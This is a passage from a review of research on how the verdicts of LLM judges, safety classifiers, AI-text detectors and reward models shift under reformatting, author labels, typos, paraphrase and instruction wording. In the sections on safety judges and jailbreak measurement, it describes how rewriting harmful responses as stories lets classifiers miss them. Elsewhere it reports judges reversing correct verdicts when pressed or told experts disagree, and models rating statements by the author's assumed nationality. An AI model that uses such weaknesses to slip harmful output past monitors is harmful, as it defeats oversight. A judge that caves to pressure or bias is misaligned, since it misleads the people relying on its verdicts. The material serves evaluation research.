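One remedy is to convert every text to the same plain layout before the evaluator receives it. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy did this before training RoBERTa on the arXiv collections, the model's average score on the four other collections rose from 0.333 to 0.652. Its scores on the arXiv collections fell by an average of 0.225 because it could no longer use the line breaks.

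Normalization can also protect human writers from having their work flagged as AI-generated. In *MELD*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) presented 400 pairs of human-written passages and AI rewrites in eight formats, including headings, bold type, lists and tables. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts. For a detector called ModernBERT-Detect, the share of human texts flagged rose to 7.7% in the worst format, but was 0.8% after normalization. Without normalization, changing a passage's format typically moved this detector's score slightly more than an AI rewrite did.

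Kirichenko's script also removed the formatting marks, but only after using them to identify headings and count bold fragments, so they could still influence the verdict. Normalization guarantees a stable verdict only if it happens before the program measures anything.

It also guarantees nothing about edits that it does not cover, and their effects can be unpredictable. *CrisisFake* (2026) compares two versions of social media posts about disasters. Both versions of each post have the same origin, so a detector of AI writing should score them alike. For one detector, Fast-DetectGPT running on a Gemma model, the average score fell by 0.48 between versions for the AI-written posts but rose by 0.06 for the human ones. An LLM judge flagged 3.2% of the AI-written posts in one version and 1.6% in the other. Detection rates were so low that neither tool was much use on these posts in either version.

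Normalization also removes formatting differences that can be a real clue to whether a machine wrote the text. In Kirichenko's corpus, a model using only four structural features reached a median AUROC of 0.978. Some of that performance may come from how language models format their answers, and some may come from the websites that supplied the human texts. The two effects can't be separated using this corpus.

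### Compressed evidence in question answering

Changing how the tested models' input is prepared can also reverse a comparison between them, even when the evaluator scores their answers by the same rule. Many question-answering systems retrieve relevant passages, shorten them with a separate program, and pass the result to a language model, called the reader, which answers the question. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) compared readers on the original passages and on a stored, compressed version that was identical for every reader.

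On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the best of 20 readers scored 31.8 percentage points higher than the worst when both had the original passages. Compressing the passages narrowed the gap to 7.8 points, raising the weaker reader's score by 23.8 points and lowering the stronger one's by 0.2. Compression also made the ranking less stable. Panthi and Abdelfattah took pairs of readers that were at least five points apart on one half of the questions and checked whether their order reversed on the other half. With the original passages, 1.5% of the pairs reversed. Compression raised that rate by 16.7 percentage points on HotpotQA, and by 32.7 points on a second benchmark, MuSiQue, when only exact answers counted. When MuSiQue answers earned partial credit for matching words, compression changed the top reader from DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B to GPT-4.1-mini.

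Much of this instability comes from the smaller gaps, as the margin model would predict. A simulation where compression had the same chance of correcting or spoiling an answer for every reader shrank the gaps and reproduced most of the extra reversals on HotpotQA and about half of those on MuSiQue under exact scoring. But the real readers reversed on both halves of the questions more often than the simulated ones, so compression probably also suits some readers better than others. A team that always uses the same compressor can reasonably choose the reader that scores best with it, but that reader may not score best with the original passages.

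## The same statement under another author's name

An evaluator's prompt may name the text's author, the author's country or the model that wrote the text. Changing that name can change the verdict even when the text stays the same. Germani and Spitale (2025) tested this in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, using 24 social and political topics and four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large.

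The same four models each wrote 50 short statements per topic in reply to a request for the right position to hold, for a total of 4,800 statements. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, with a short explanation, under ten conditions. The prompt either gave no author or attributed the text to "a person", to a person from China, France or the US, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name and country. This produced 192,000 ratings (4,800 statements × 10 conditions × 4 models).

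When no author was named, the models mostly agreed with the statements, whichever model had written them. In the May 2025 preprint, released six months before the *Science Advances* version, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. This makes some sense, because every statement was a model's answer when asked for the right position. With agreement this high, naming an author could lower ratings much more than it could raise them.

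### When the author is "a person from China"

DeepSeek's average agreement was 6.18 percentage points lower when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China" than when it named no author. The other three models' averages fell too, but by less.

The drop was much larger on the three international relations topics (Taiwan's sovereignty, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza). On these topics, it was 24.43 points for DeepSeek, 14.22 for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral and 2.64 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant, but o3-mini's smaller drop was. This is possible because the test compared ranks rather than averages.

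These topics make up an eighth of the statements, so they contribute about 3.1 of DeepSeek's 6.18 points. The average drop on the other 21 topics is about 3.6 points. Within international relations, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine but rose by 1.17 on Gaza. Each topic has the same number of statements, so these figures imply a drop of about 51 points on Taiwan, though Germani and Spitale describe the pattern on Ukraine as only slightly weaker.

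Gaza, environmental topics and healthcare were exceptions. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral both rated statements slightly higher with a Chinese author and slightly lower with an American one. The Chinese label had no visible effect on environmental topics. On healthcare, the American label rather than the Chinese one lowered agreement, especially for Grok 2.

### One statement about Taiwan

Some individual ratings changed far more than the averages. The table shows four examples that Germani and Spitale chose to discuss.

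| Judge | Position taken in the statement | Agreement, "a person" | Other author | Agreement, other author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Taiwan is a sovereign state | 85% | A person from China | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Ukraine is right and Russia is wrong | 95% | A person from China | 15% |
| DeepSeek | The press should be independent | 95% | A person from China | 20% |
| Grok 2 | Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | 95% | A person from the USA | 0% |

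Grok 2 wrote the Taiwan statement, which argues for recognising the island as an independent state on grounds of democracy and self-determination. When the statement was attributed to "a person", DeepSeek's explanation praised the argument's coherence but noted that it overlooked the complexities of the One-China policy. When it was attributed to "a person from China", DeepSeek rejected it because it conflicted with the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold that position and so should not support independence.

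This is a reversal by any reasonable cutoff, but it is weak evidence of how often reversals happen. DeepSeek rated the statement only once under each condition, so some of the 85-point change could be noise. The first rating was also unusually high. With no author named, DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok 2's statements on Taiwan was only 56%, the lowest of any pairing on that topic. The averages are better evidence that the label had an effect, because they cover thousands of ratings.

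Germani and Spitale suggest that the models rate a statement against the view they expect its author to hold. This would explain why naming an American author lowered Grok 2's agreement with public healthcare, and it fits the results on Gaza and the environment better than a general hostility to Chinese authors would. They also suggest that later training may have rewarded the models for repeating official positions on controversial subjects. The study doesn't separate these explanations. A direct test would be to name a Chinese author for statements that defend Beijing's position on Taiwan. If the first explanation is right, agreement should not fall.

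### When the author's identity is evidence

A metamorphic relation that requires the same verdict under every author is valid for some questions and wrong for others.

| Question for the judge | Should the author matter? |
|---|---|
| Does this argument contain a fallacy? | No |
| How well written is this text? | No |
| Do you agree with this position? | No, if the text gives its own reasons |
| Did this event happen as described? | Yes, since a witness knows more than a stranger |
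| Is this rule legally binding? | Yes, since that depends on who issued it |
| Is this view typical of the author's country? | Yes |

Germani and Spitale asked for agreement with policy positions rather than eyewitness reports, so the author's nationality was no evidence that a position was right or wrong. DeepSeek's explanation for the Taiwan rating would have been a sensible answer to the last question in the table, but Germani and Spitale had not asked that question.

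Law is the clearest case where the source matters. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with medicine, where a claim holds if the evidence supports it. A legal claim also depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the rank of the source, so an automated judge that ignored where a rule came from would get legal questions wrong. But a model can give a source too much weight. The researchers tested this on models answering exam questions, rather than judging other texts. When they altered the legal texts supplied with the questions, the models tended to trust the false but authoritative-looking versions over what they already knew, and larger models did so more.

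LLM judges can largely ignore who wrote a comment when assessing it for fallacies, where authorship should not matter. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels describing the author hardly changed LLM judgments of whether comments contained fallacies. People were more easily taken in by a fallacy when the label said that a human, or a human with AI assistance, had written the comment. One possible reason the LLM result differs from Germani and Spitale's is that "Is this a fallacy?" is a narrower question than "Do you agree?", so a label has less room to influence the answer. The fallacy result also suggests that Spitale's advice to use language models as "useful assistants, but never judges" is too broad. He gave that advice in *LLM judgement*, a University of Zurich news item on the earlier study.

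### Human names and AI names

The label had a large effect on judgments of literary style, a much vaguer criterion. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people and 13 models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau alongside versions by GPT-4, with no labels, correct labels or false ones. Both groups favoured passages labelled "human", but the bias was 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for the people.

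Newer models show smaller effects on a simpler task. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10. Popov wrote all four without AI. Only the filename in the prompt changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each model rated each combination of document and filename 152 times, so noise is a much smaller problem than in single ratings.

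This only partly tests the anti-Chinese finding, because a surname is a weaker cue than a stated nationality and the documents were not about geopolitics. The table shows how much higher or lower a document scored with "Chen" in the filename than with "Sergey".

| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07* | −0.21* | −0.11* |
| Book extract | −0.08* | +0.07 | −0.35* |
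| Article on junior chess | −0.01 | −0.28* | +0.01 |
| Economics exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22* | +0.24* |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

\* Significant at the 1% level, without correction for multiple tests

The averages are close to zero partly because effects in opposite directions cancel. Gemini 4 Argon scored the book extract a third of a point lower and the exam answer a quarter of a point higher when the author was named "Chen".

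AI names also had a mixed effect. Compared with "Sergey" or no name, they lowered the same documents' average score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon but raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a second experiment, on 90 texts written by language models, all three judges gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human ones. Popov estimated that about 63% of the variation due to labels on these texts was the same for every text for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but only 18% was for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Correcting for each label's average effect would therefore leave most of that variation in Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores.

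The label's effect also varied with how the judge received the file. When the prompt contained the exam answer and its filename, a "Claude" label raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score from 3.56 to 4.25. When another Claude model ran the same judge on uploaded files, the label lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. This was a small exploratory check on one document, and the two setups also differed in their tools and context.

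A judge can learn from a model's name whether a text is its own, but the name can also carry a reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by using only the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model". They also removed writing style as a clue by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated these selections on a seven-point scale. The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, and the true source made almost no difference. Judges' own selections averaged 4.92 with the "own" label and 4.50 with the "another" label, while other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48.

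All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. But in Germani and Spitale's study, three of the four models agreed less with a statement, on average, when told they had written it. The tasks differ, and so do the labels, since Germani and Spitale gave the model's name and country. Telling a judge that it wrote something therefore doesn't predictably make its verdict more or less favorable.

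When the criterion doesn't depend on authorship, the simplest precaution is to remove names, filenames and other metadata before judging. This works only to the extent that the text itself doesn't reveal the author.

### When someone disputes the verdict

A judge may also receive information about people after giving its verdict, for instance that someone disagrees. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between two answers for 100 prompts at temperature zero. Repeating the comparison changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judge to reconsider changed none. But a follow-up message arguing for the rejected answer reversed 49% of the verdicts, and 74% when it invoked the authority of experts.

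These messages always opposed the judge's first verdict, so a reversal could mean either that the judge followed the recommendation or that it took any challenge as a sign of error. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second version in which the recommended answer did not depend on the first verdict. The judge reversed 19.4% of its verdicts in this version, and 31.7% when the message invoked authority. Its final choice matched the recommendation 49.4% of the time, slightly less than the 51.3% after a neutral request.

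If neutral requests again changed nothing, these figures imply that about 9% of all verdicts moved towards the recommended answer and about 11% moved away from it. Judges changed their verdicts about as often when the message supported them as when it opposed them. The figures also imply that opposing messages succeeded about 18% of the time in this version, compared with 49% in the first. Different targeting alone can't explain that gap, so the 49% should not be read as a typical rate.

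The revisions in the first version made the judges less accurate, taking human preferences as the standard. Initially, 68% of the verdicts with a human label were correct. Judges reversed 45% of the correct verdicts and 54% of the incorrect ones, so a wrong verdict was somewhat more likely to change. But there were more correct verdicts to lose:

- correct verdicts lost: 0.68 × 45% ≈ 31%
- incorrect verdicts fixed: 0.32 × 54% ≈ 17%

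About 64% of the reversals were harmful. At these rates, challenging a judge would improve its accuracy only if fewer than about 55% of its initial verdicts were correct. The damage was much smaller in the second version, where agreement with people fell from 63.7% to 60.5% after messages that invoked authority and did not fall after the other kinds.

Changing a verdict because an expert disagrees is not always a mistake. Suppose a judge is right on 68% of pairs and an expert, independently, on 90%. When they disagree, the chance that the judge is right is

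0.68 × 0.10 / (0.68 × 0.10 + 0.32 × 0.90) ≈ 19%

and the judge should switch. In the first experiment, though, the message claimed disagreement whatever the verdict was. A claim that appears regardless of the truth carries no information, so the chance that the judge was right was still 68%. The judge could not tell this from the message alone. Anyone who lets a judge reconsider therefore needs to control who can report an expert's opinion and how the system checks it.

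Newer judges also change their verdicts when challenged, some far more often than others. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as safety classification, toxicity detection and recognising AI-written text. To measure how often verdicts changed without any new information, the researchers repeated the input, added a random string or swapped the order of two arguments. On average, these changes altered 2% to 9% of a judge's verdicts. A single challenge changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable of the nine without a challenge, at 2%, yet it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. On five-point scales, the study counted only changes of at least two points.

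Most of the changes again moved the verdict away from the correct label. The share was 56% to 63% for scripted challenges and 70% when a second model argued against the verdict. Only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge had a statistically significant majority of corrections.

These percentages don't show that challenges are more likely to overturn correct verdicts than wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, every change either makes a correct verdict wrong or corrects a wrong one, so if changes were random, the share that did harm would equal the judge's initial accuracy. In Dutta and Moharir's first experiment, that share was 64% and the initial accuracy was 68%, so the judges changed correct verdicts at a somewhat lower rate than wrong ones.

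The researchers at Meta deliberately selected difficult items, which raised the rates at which verdicts changed. On an unselected sample from one safety dataset, the rates for scripted challenges were 5.3 to 12.7 percentage points lower, although the rate when a second model argued was almost the same (70.3% against 69.7%). The researchers did not test people the same way, so it is unclear whether human judges would change their verdicts less often.

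Real disagreement between judges predicted unstable verdicts better than repeating one judge or swapping the order of the arguments did. The larger the majority among the nine models' first verdicts on an item, the less often challenges changed the verdict, with a median correlation of −0.58. This method needs only one verdict from each model, and it identifies items for a person to check before anyone has disputed the result.

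## Typing errors, writing style and judges of bias and harm

Typing errors and writing style are part of the text, unlike an author's name, which a tester can delete before judging. They matter most for evaluators that look for prejudice or harm, because these often read unedited posts and chats. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how such surface noise affects LLM judges of social bias.

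The FABLE benchmark contains 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes two employees on a double shift, one of whom was exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked the stamina. Nothing in the question indicates which one it was, so a careful response declines to choose. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a response for each combination of 42 such questions and 91 pairs of names. A judge then decides whether each response supports person A, supports person B or stays neutral.

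The study counts a verdict for either person as "biased". It doesn't check whether that person is the one the stereotype would suggest.

A script added five kinds of noise to the responses:

- **Typos** swap, drop or replace letters.
- **Informal spelling** uses forms such as "u" for "you", stretches words and adds endings such as "lol".
- **Punctuation noise** removes punctuation marks and capital letters.
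- **Colloquial noise** is like informal spelling, but it replaces "lol" with particles from other varieties of English, such as "lah" and "yaar".
- **Combined noise** applies informal spelling, typos and punctuation noise in turn.

Here is one sentence before and after the script added typos at full strength:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | Unfortunately, we don't have any information about the stamina of Debra Reeves. |
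| Typos | Unfortunatepy, we don'r tave an informatiom abut ghe sfamina of Derba Reevea. |

The results below come from a milder setting, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers consider closest to real user text. At this setting, typos changed about 27% of the words, which is similar to the share of non-standard spellings in real text messages. Combined noise changed 47%, so it is noisier than a typical message.

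### How often noise changed the verdict

The researchers compared each judge's verdict on the noisy text with its own verdict on the clean text. The table shows the flip rates.

| Noise | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 4.3% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Informal | 10.6% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Colloquial | 12.0% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Typos | 10.7% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
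| Combined | 12.3% | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The study does not report how often the judges changed their verdicts when given identical input again. For the three open-weight judges, that rate was probably close to zero, because the researchers ran them locally and without random sampling. GPT-5.4 is a hosted model, and Ayyagari's hosted judges sometimes changed their verdicts on identical input. GPT-5.4's flip rate of about 2% may therefore have little to do with the noise added to the input.

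### Neutral verdicts that became biased

The two weakest judges flipped mostly in one direction. The table counts flips from neutral to biased, from biased to neutral, and from one person to the other.

| Judge | Typos: neutral to biased | Typos: biased to neutral | Combined: neutral to biased | Combined: biased to neutral | Combined: person to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 | 183 |
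| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 | 45 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 | 13 |

Only the person-to-person flips are reversals, but the moves into and out of neutral determine how much bias a study reports. When typos were added for Llama-3.1-8B, moves from neutral to biased outnumbered moves from biased to neutral by 120 to 1. The judge had called only 55% of the clean responses neutral, so a larger supply of neutral verdicts cannot explain the imbalance. Typos turned about 11% of its neutral verdicts into biased ones and about 0.1% of its biased verdicts into neutral ones.

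The exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on just two flips. The researchers repeated the combined test on Llama-3.1-8B three times, corrupting different words each time, and got ratios from 68 to 96. The direction is much more certain, because with combined noise, moves to "biased" outnumbered moves to "neutral" on 41 of the 42 questions for Llama-3.1-8B and on 39 for Qwen3-8B.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to take in the whole response to call it neutral but may pick a person from a single surviving fragment. Noise would then make the evidence harder to combine, and the judge would commit too early. If so, the asymmetry should be weaker in judges that read noisy text well, and it is. With typos, the ratio was 120 for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.6 for Qwen3-8B, 3.4 for Gemma-4-12B and 1.3 for GPT-5.4. Moves to "neutral" were more common than moves away from it in only eight of the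 100 combinations of judge, noise type and strength, and none of those eight differences was statistically significant.

The study doesn't test this explanation directly, and Llama-3.1-8B's flips suggest that something else was also happening. With combined noise, 258 of the model's 288 moves out of neutral went to person B. It also switched from A to B 135 times but from B to A only 48 times. It had already favoured B on the clean text, by 30% to 15%, so the noise seems to have strengthened an existing preference. In the margin model's terms, noise may have weakened the evidence in the text until a constant preference for B decided the verdict. The prompt always listed B second, so that preference could be position bias. Swapping the two names would show whether it is.

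These figures measure only how stable the verdicts were. The researchers did not check whether the verdicts on the clean text were right, so in principle the noise could have revealed bias that the judge had missed. They consider this unlikely because the script added no relevant content and the flips became more common as the text got worse. But nobody checked whether the noisy versions still meant the same thing to human readers. A judge might also have matched a misspelled name to the most similar option without considering what the response said about that person.

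Noise turned 10.2% of the neutral verdicts on religion into biased ones, compared with 7.8% on disability and 3.7% on age. But each category has only six questions, so the ranking may reflect the particular questions more than the subjects.

### Dialects

Colloquial noise is a poor substitute for a real dialect, because a dialect also has its own grammar. Research on dialects has found large effects, but not always in the same direction. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American English.

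*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters that screen prompts for image generators, using translations of the same prompts into several dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. Another filter caught fewer toxic prompts when they were in dialect. Testers therefore have to measure the direction of the error for each filter and dialect.

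### What one-sided flips do to a count

Suppose a researcher uses a judge to count the biased texts in a collection of 1,000. Without noise, the judge would label 50 of them biased, but noise changes some of its verdicts. The table shows the new count for three invented pairs of flip rates.

| Neutral verdicts that become biased | Biased verdicts that become neutral | Texts counted as biased |
|---|---|---|
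| 3% | 0.5% | 78 |
| 3% | 3% | 77 |
| 0.5% | 3% | 53 |

In the first row, 3% of the 950 neutral verdicts change to "biased", which adds 28.5 texts, and 0.5% of the 50 biased verdicts change to "neutral", which removes 0.25. The biased count therefore rises from 50 to about 78. In the second row, equal percentages don't cancel out because neutral texts are 19 times as common, so almost all the error comes from neutral verdicts changing to "biased". A judge that erred mostly in the other direction, as in the third row, would give a count much closer to 50.

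This can also create a false difference between two groups. If two forums contain equal amounts of bias but people on one type carelessly, a fragile judge will report more bias there.

Content moderation has the same problem, and the error is worse when violations are rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If θ is the true share, r is the share of violations that the model catches and f is the share of acceptable content that it wrongly flags, then

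measured share = r·θ + f·(1 − θ)

When only 0.1% of views go to violations, a false alarm rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured share. Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions mainly to reduce false alarms.

Someone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true share:

θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

If we treat the clean verdicts as correct, the first row of the table has r = 0.995 and f = 0.03. The measured share is 7.825%, and the formula corrects it to the original 5%. But the error rates must be estimated on the same kind of text as the measured share. A researcher who estimated them on clean text would find no errors to correct and would still report 7.8%.

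The correction also needs a judge that separates the two classes well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small. With r = 0.55 and f = 0.50, a measured share of 52% gives an estimate of 40%, and 53% gives 60%.

### Harmful responses in another style

A safety judge decides whether a model's response to a request is harmful. Calling a harmful response safe is the more serious error, because the response then gets through. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing style alone can cause such errors. They took 50 responses that people had labelled harmful and 50 labelled harmless, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. An annotator who had not seen the originals then labelled the rewrites, and the new labels matched the old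 ones on at least 99% of the responses in each style.

The table shows the share of harmful responses each judge missed. The last column shows how stories changed the share of harmless responses each judge wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Original | List | News | Story | Harmless flagged, original to story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% to 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% to 4% |
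| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% to 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% to 18% |

With only 50 harmful responses, each one counts for two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the originals and 18 of the stories, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. WildGuard missed 1 of the originals and 6 of the stories, which could be due to chance.

For the first three judges, stories reduced both correct and incorrect flags, as a higher threshold for calling something harmful would. LLaMA Guard shifted slightly in the opposite direction, so lowering every judge's threshold would not fix the problem.

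Ordinary paraphrases can also change a safety verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give an example in which a judge scored two refusals differently on a scale where 1 means safe. It scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, just below the threshold.

Six safety judges scored paraphrased responses. When the original score was confidently safe, at least one paraphrase crossed the threshold in under 1% of cases. When it was confidently unsafe, the figure ranged from 36% to 75% across judges. A case counts if the verdict changes on any one of several paraphrases, so these are not flip rates in the usual sense.

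Some of the changes may also have been correct, because the small language model that wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept their meaning made mistakes. One paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows some people in, and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the judges to give all the paraphrases of a response a similar score. Using the average score as the target made verdicts more stable, partly by pushing them all towards "safe", but slightly lowered accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled responses. Targets that usually leaned towards "unsafe" also made verdicts flip less often, and they raised average accuracy. A developer who measured only stability could have chosen the average-score target despite its lower accuracy.

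### Rewording the safety judge's instructions

Rewording a judge's instructions can affect its verdicts as much as rewording the response. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged them under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions.

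Some instructions differed in procedure, such as asking the judge to assess each claim separately. But two versions that differed only in phrasing gave DeepSeek V3 13.3% and 33.3%. The stricter version called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", although Zhang did not test whether that phrase caused the difference.

DeepSeek V3 almost always ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest. The order of the models between them was less stable. With one set of instructions, GLM-5 had a higher harmful share than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (7.9% versus 5.8%), but with another it had a lower one (15.0% versus 16.8%).

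Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, where the share judged harmful changed by up to 39.6 percentage points. In every other category it changed by less than six points. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so these may be close calls in the margin model's sense. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which instructions were right.

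### Which method looks most successful

Safety researchers also use judges to compare methods of getting a model to produce harmful content. They usually count a method as successful on a request if the judge flags at least one response, and the success rate is the share of requests on which the method succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them, because the tests differ or measure harm poorly.

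*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how judge errors affect these comparisons. The researchers applied five methods to four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People then rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

An automatic judge had already flagged all of these responses. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% next to that number, but it also reports that ratings became less common as they rose from 1 to 5, which fits 22%.

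The researchers then gave four other judges a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The labelled set left out every response that the first judge had considered safe, including most of the obvious refusals. The result therefore covers only responses that were truly harmful or had misled the first judge, and doesn't mean that safety judges are guessing in general.

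False alarms help some methods more than others. One method, Best-of-N, generates many responses to a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among N harmless responses is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

This probability rises from about 10% for ten responses to 63% for a hundred, so a method can appear to succeed just by giving the judge more chances to make a mistake.

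The proposed correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. The invented figures below show how this can change the winner.

| Method | Measured success | Precision | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Y | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Something similar happened in the study's main example, where Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate and the lowest corrected one.

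The correction accounts for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the judge missed. For single responses, the measured share times precision equals r·θ, so the result is too low whenever r is below 1. If a judge missed 36% of harmful responses, as the HarmBench classifier did with stories, the corrected figure would be 64% of the true one. A method that tended to produce stories would look less successful than it was. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses both error rates, in a formula equivalent to the one for θ above. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cannot be used to estimate how many harmful responses the judge missed, because people rated only responses that the first judge had flagged.

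Multiplying by precision is also only approximate when the success rate counts requests. If each of a request's k flagged responses is harmful with probability 20%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 20% for one response and 89% for ten. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. The real gain is probably smaller than this calculation suggests, because a judge that misclassifies one response to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones.

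Adding more judges did not solve the problem either. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. In the Meta study of challenged verdicts, agreement between models predicted which verdicts would stay the same, but it is evidently a much weaker predictor of which ones are right.

The researchers also released ReliableBench, which contains the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy is 70% on these requests, compared with 57% on all 100. Part of that gain may come from choosing the requests and measuring accuracy on the same data. The subset also leaves out the harms that are hardest for judges to recognise, so a model could do well on it and still produce those harms.

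## Reward models given reworded or reformatted answers

Rewriting a response can change a reward model's score, just as it can change a safety judge's label. Most reward models score one answer at a time, so they can't have a position bias. They also score without random sampling, so their repeat baseline should be close to zero. If the ranking of two answers reverses after a rewrite, the rewrite is almost certainly the cause.

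Their training often uses the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, it treats

σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

as the probability that a person prefers the first one. Scores of 2.3 and 1.1 give a probability of 77%.

Reward models are usually tested on ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer labelled better. Random scores would be right on half the pairs, so an accuracy well below 50%, such as 10%, means that something in the text moves the model's scores in the wrong direction.

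Accuracy before and after an edit also limits how many verdicts can have reversed. If it falls from a to b, then

a − b ≤ flip rate ≤ a − b + 2 × min(1 − a, b)

If every changed verdict went from right to wrong, the flip rate equals the drop in accuracy, which is the lowest it can be. The flip rate is higher if some wrong verdicts became right, because each of these offsets a change in the other direction. A fall in accuracy from 96% to 10% means that between 86% and 94% of the verdicts reversed, while a fall from 91% to 90% means that between 1% and 19% did.

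### Twenty-eight edits to one benchmark

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways and measured how ranking accuracy changed. They tested ten evaluators that were among the best on RewardBench in December 2024. Seven are reward models that score each answer separately, and the other three are LLM judges that compare both answers in one prompt.

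The edits fall into three groups:

- Ten imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases, typing errors and speech recognition errors.
- Nine use fixed templates, for example to add quotation marks, a random web link or a meaningless phrase.
- Nine target particular tasks, such as changing the layout of a maths solution or adding comments to code.

Here is a paraphrased item. The second answer is worse because it names three animals instead of two.

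| | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Name two animal species that live in the ocean. | Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea. |
| Better answer | Dolphin and shark. | Shark and dolphin. |
| Worse answer | Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins. | The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including sharks, whales, and dolphins. |

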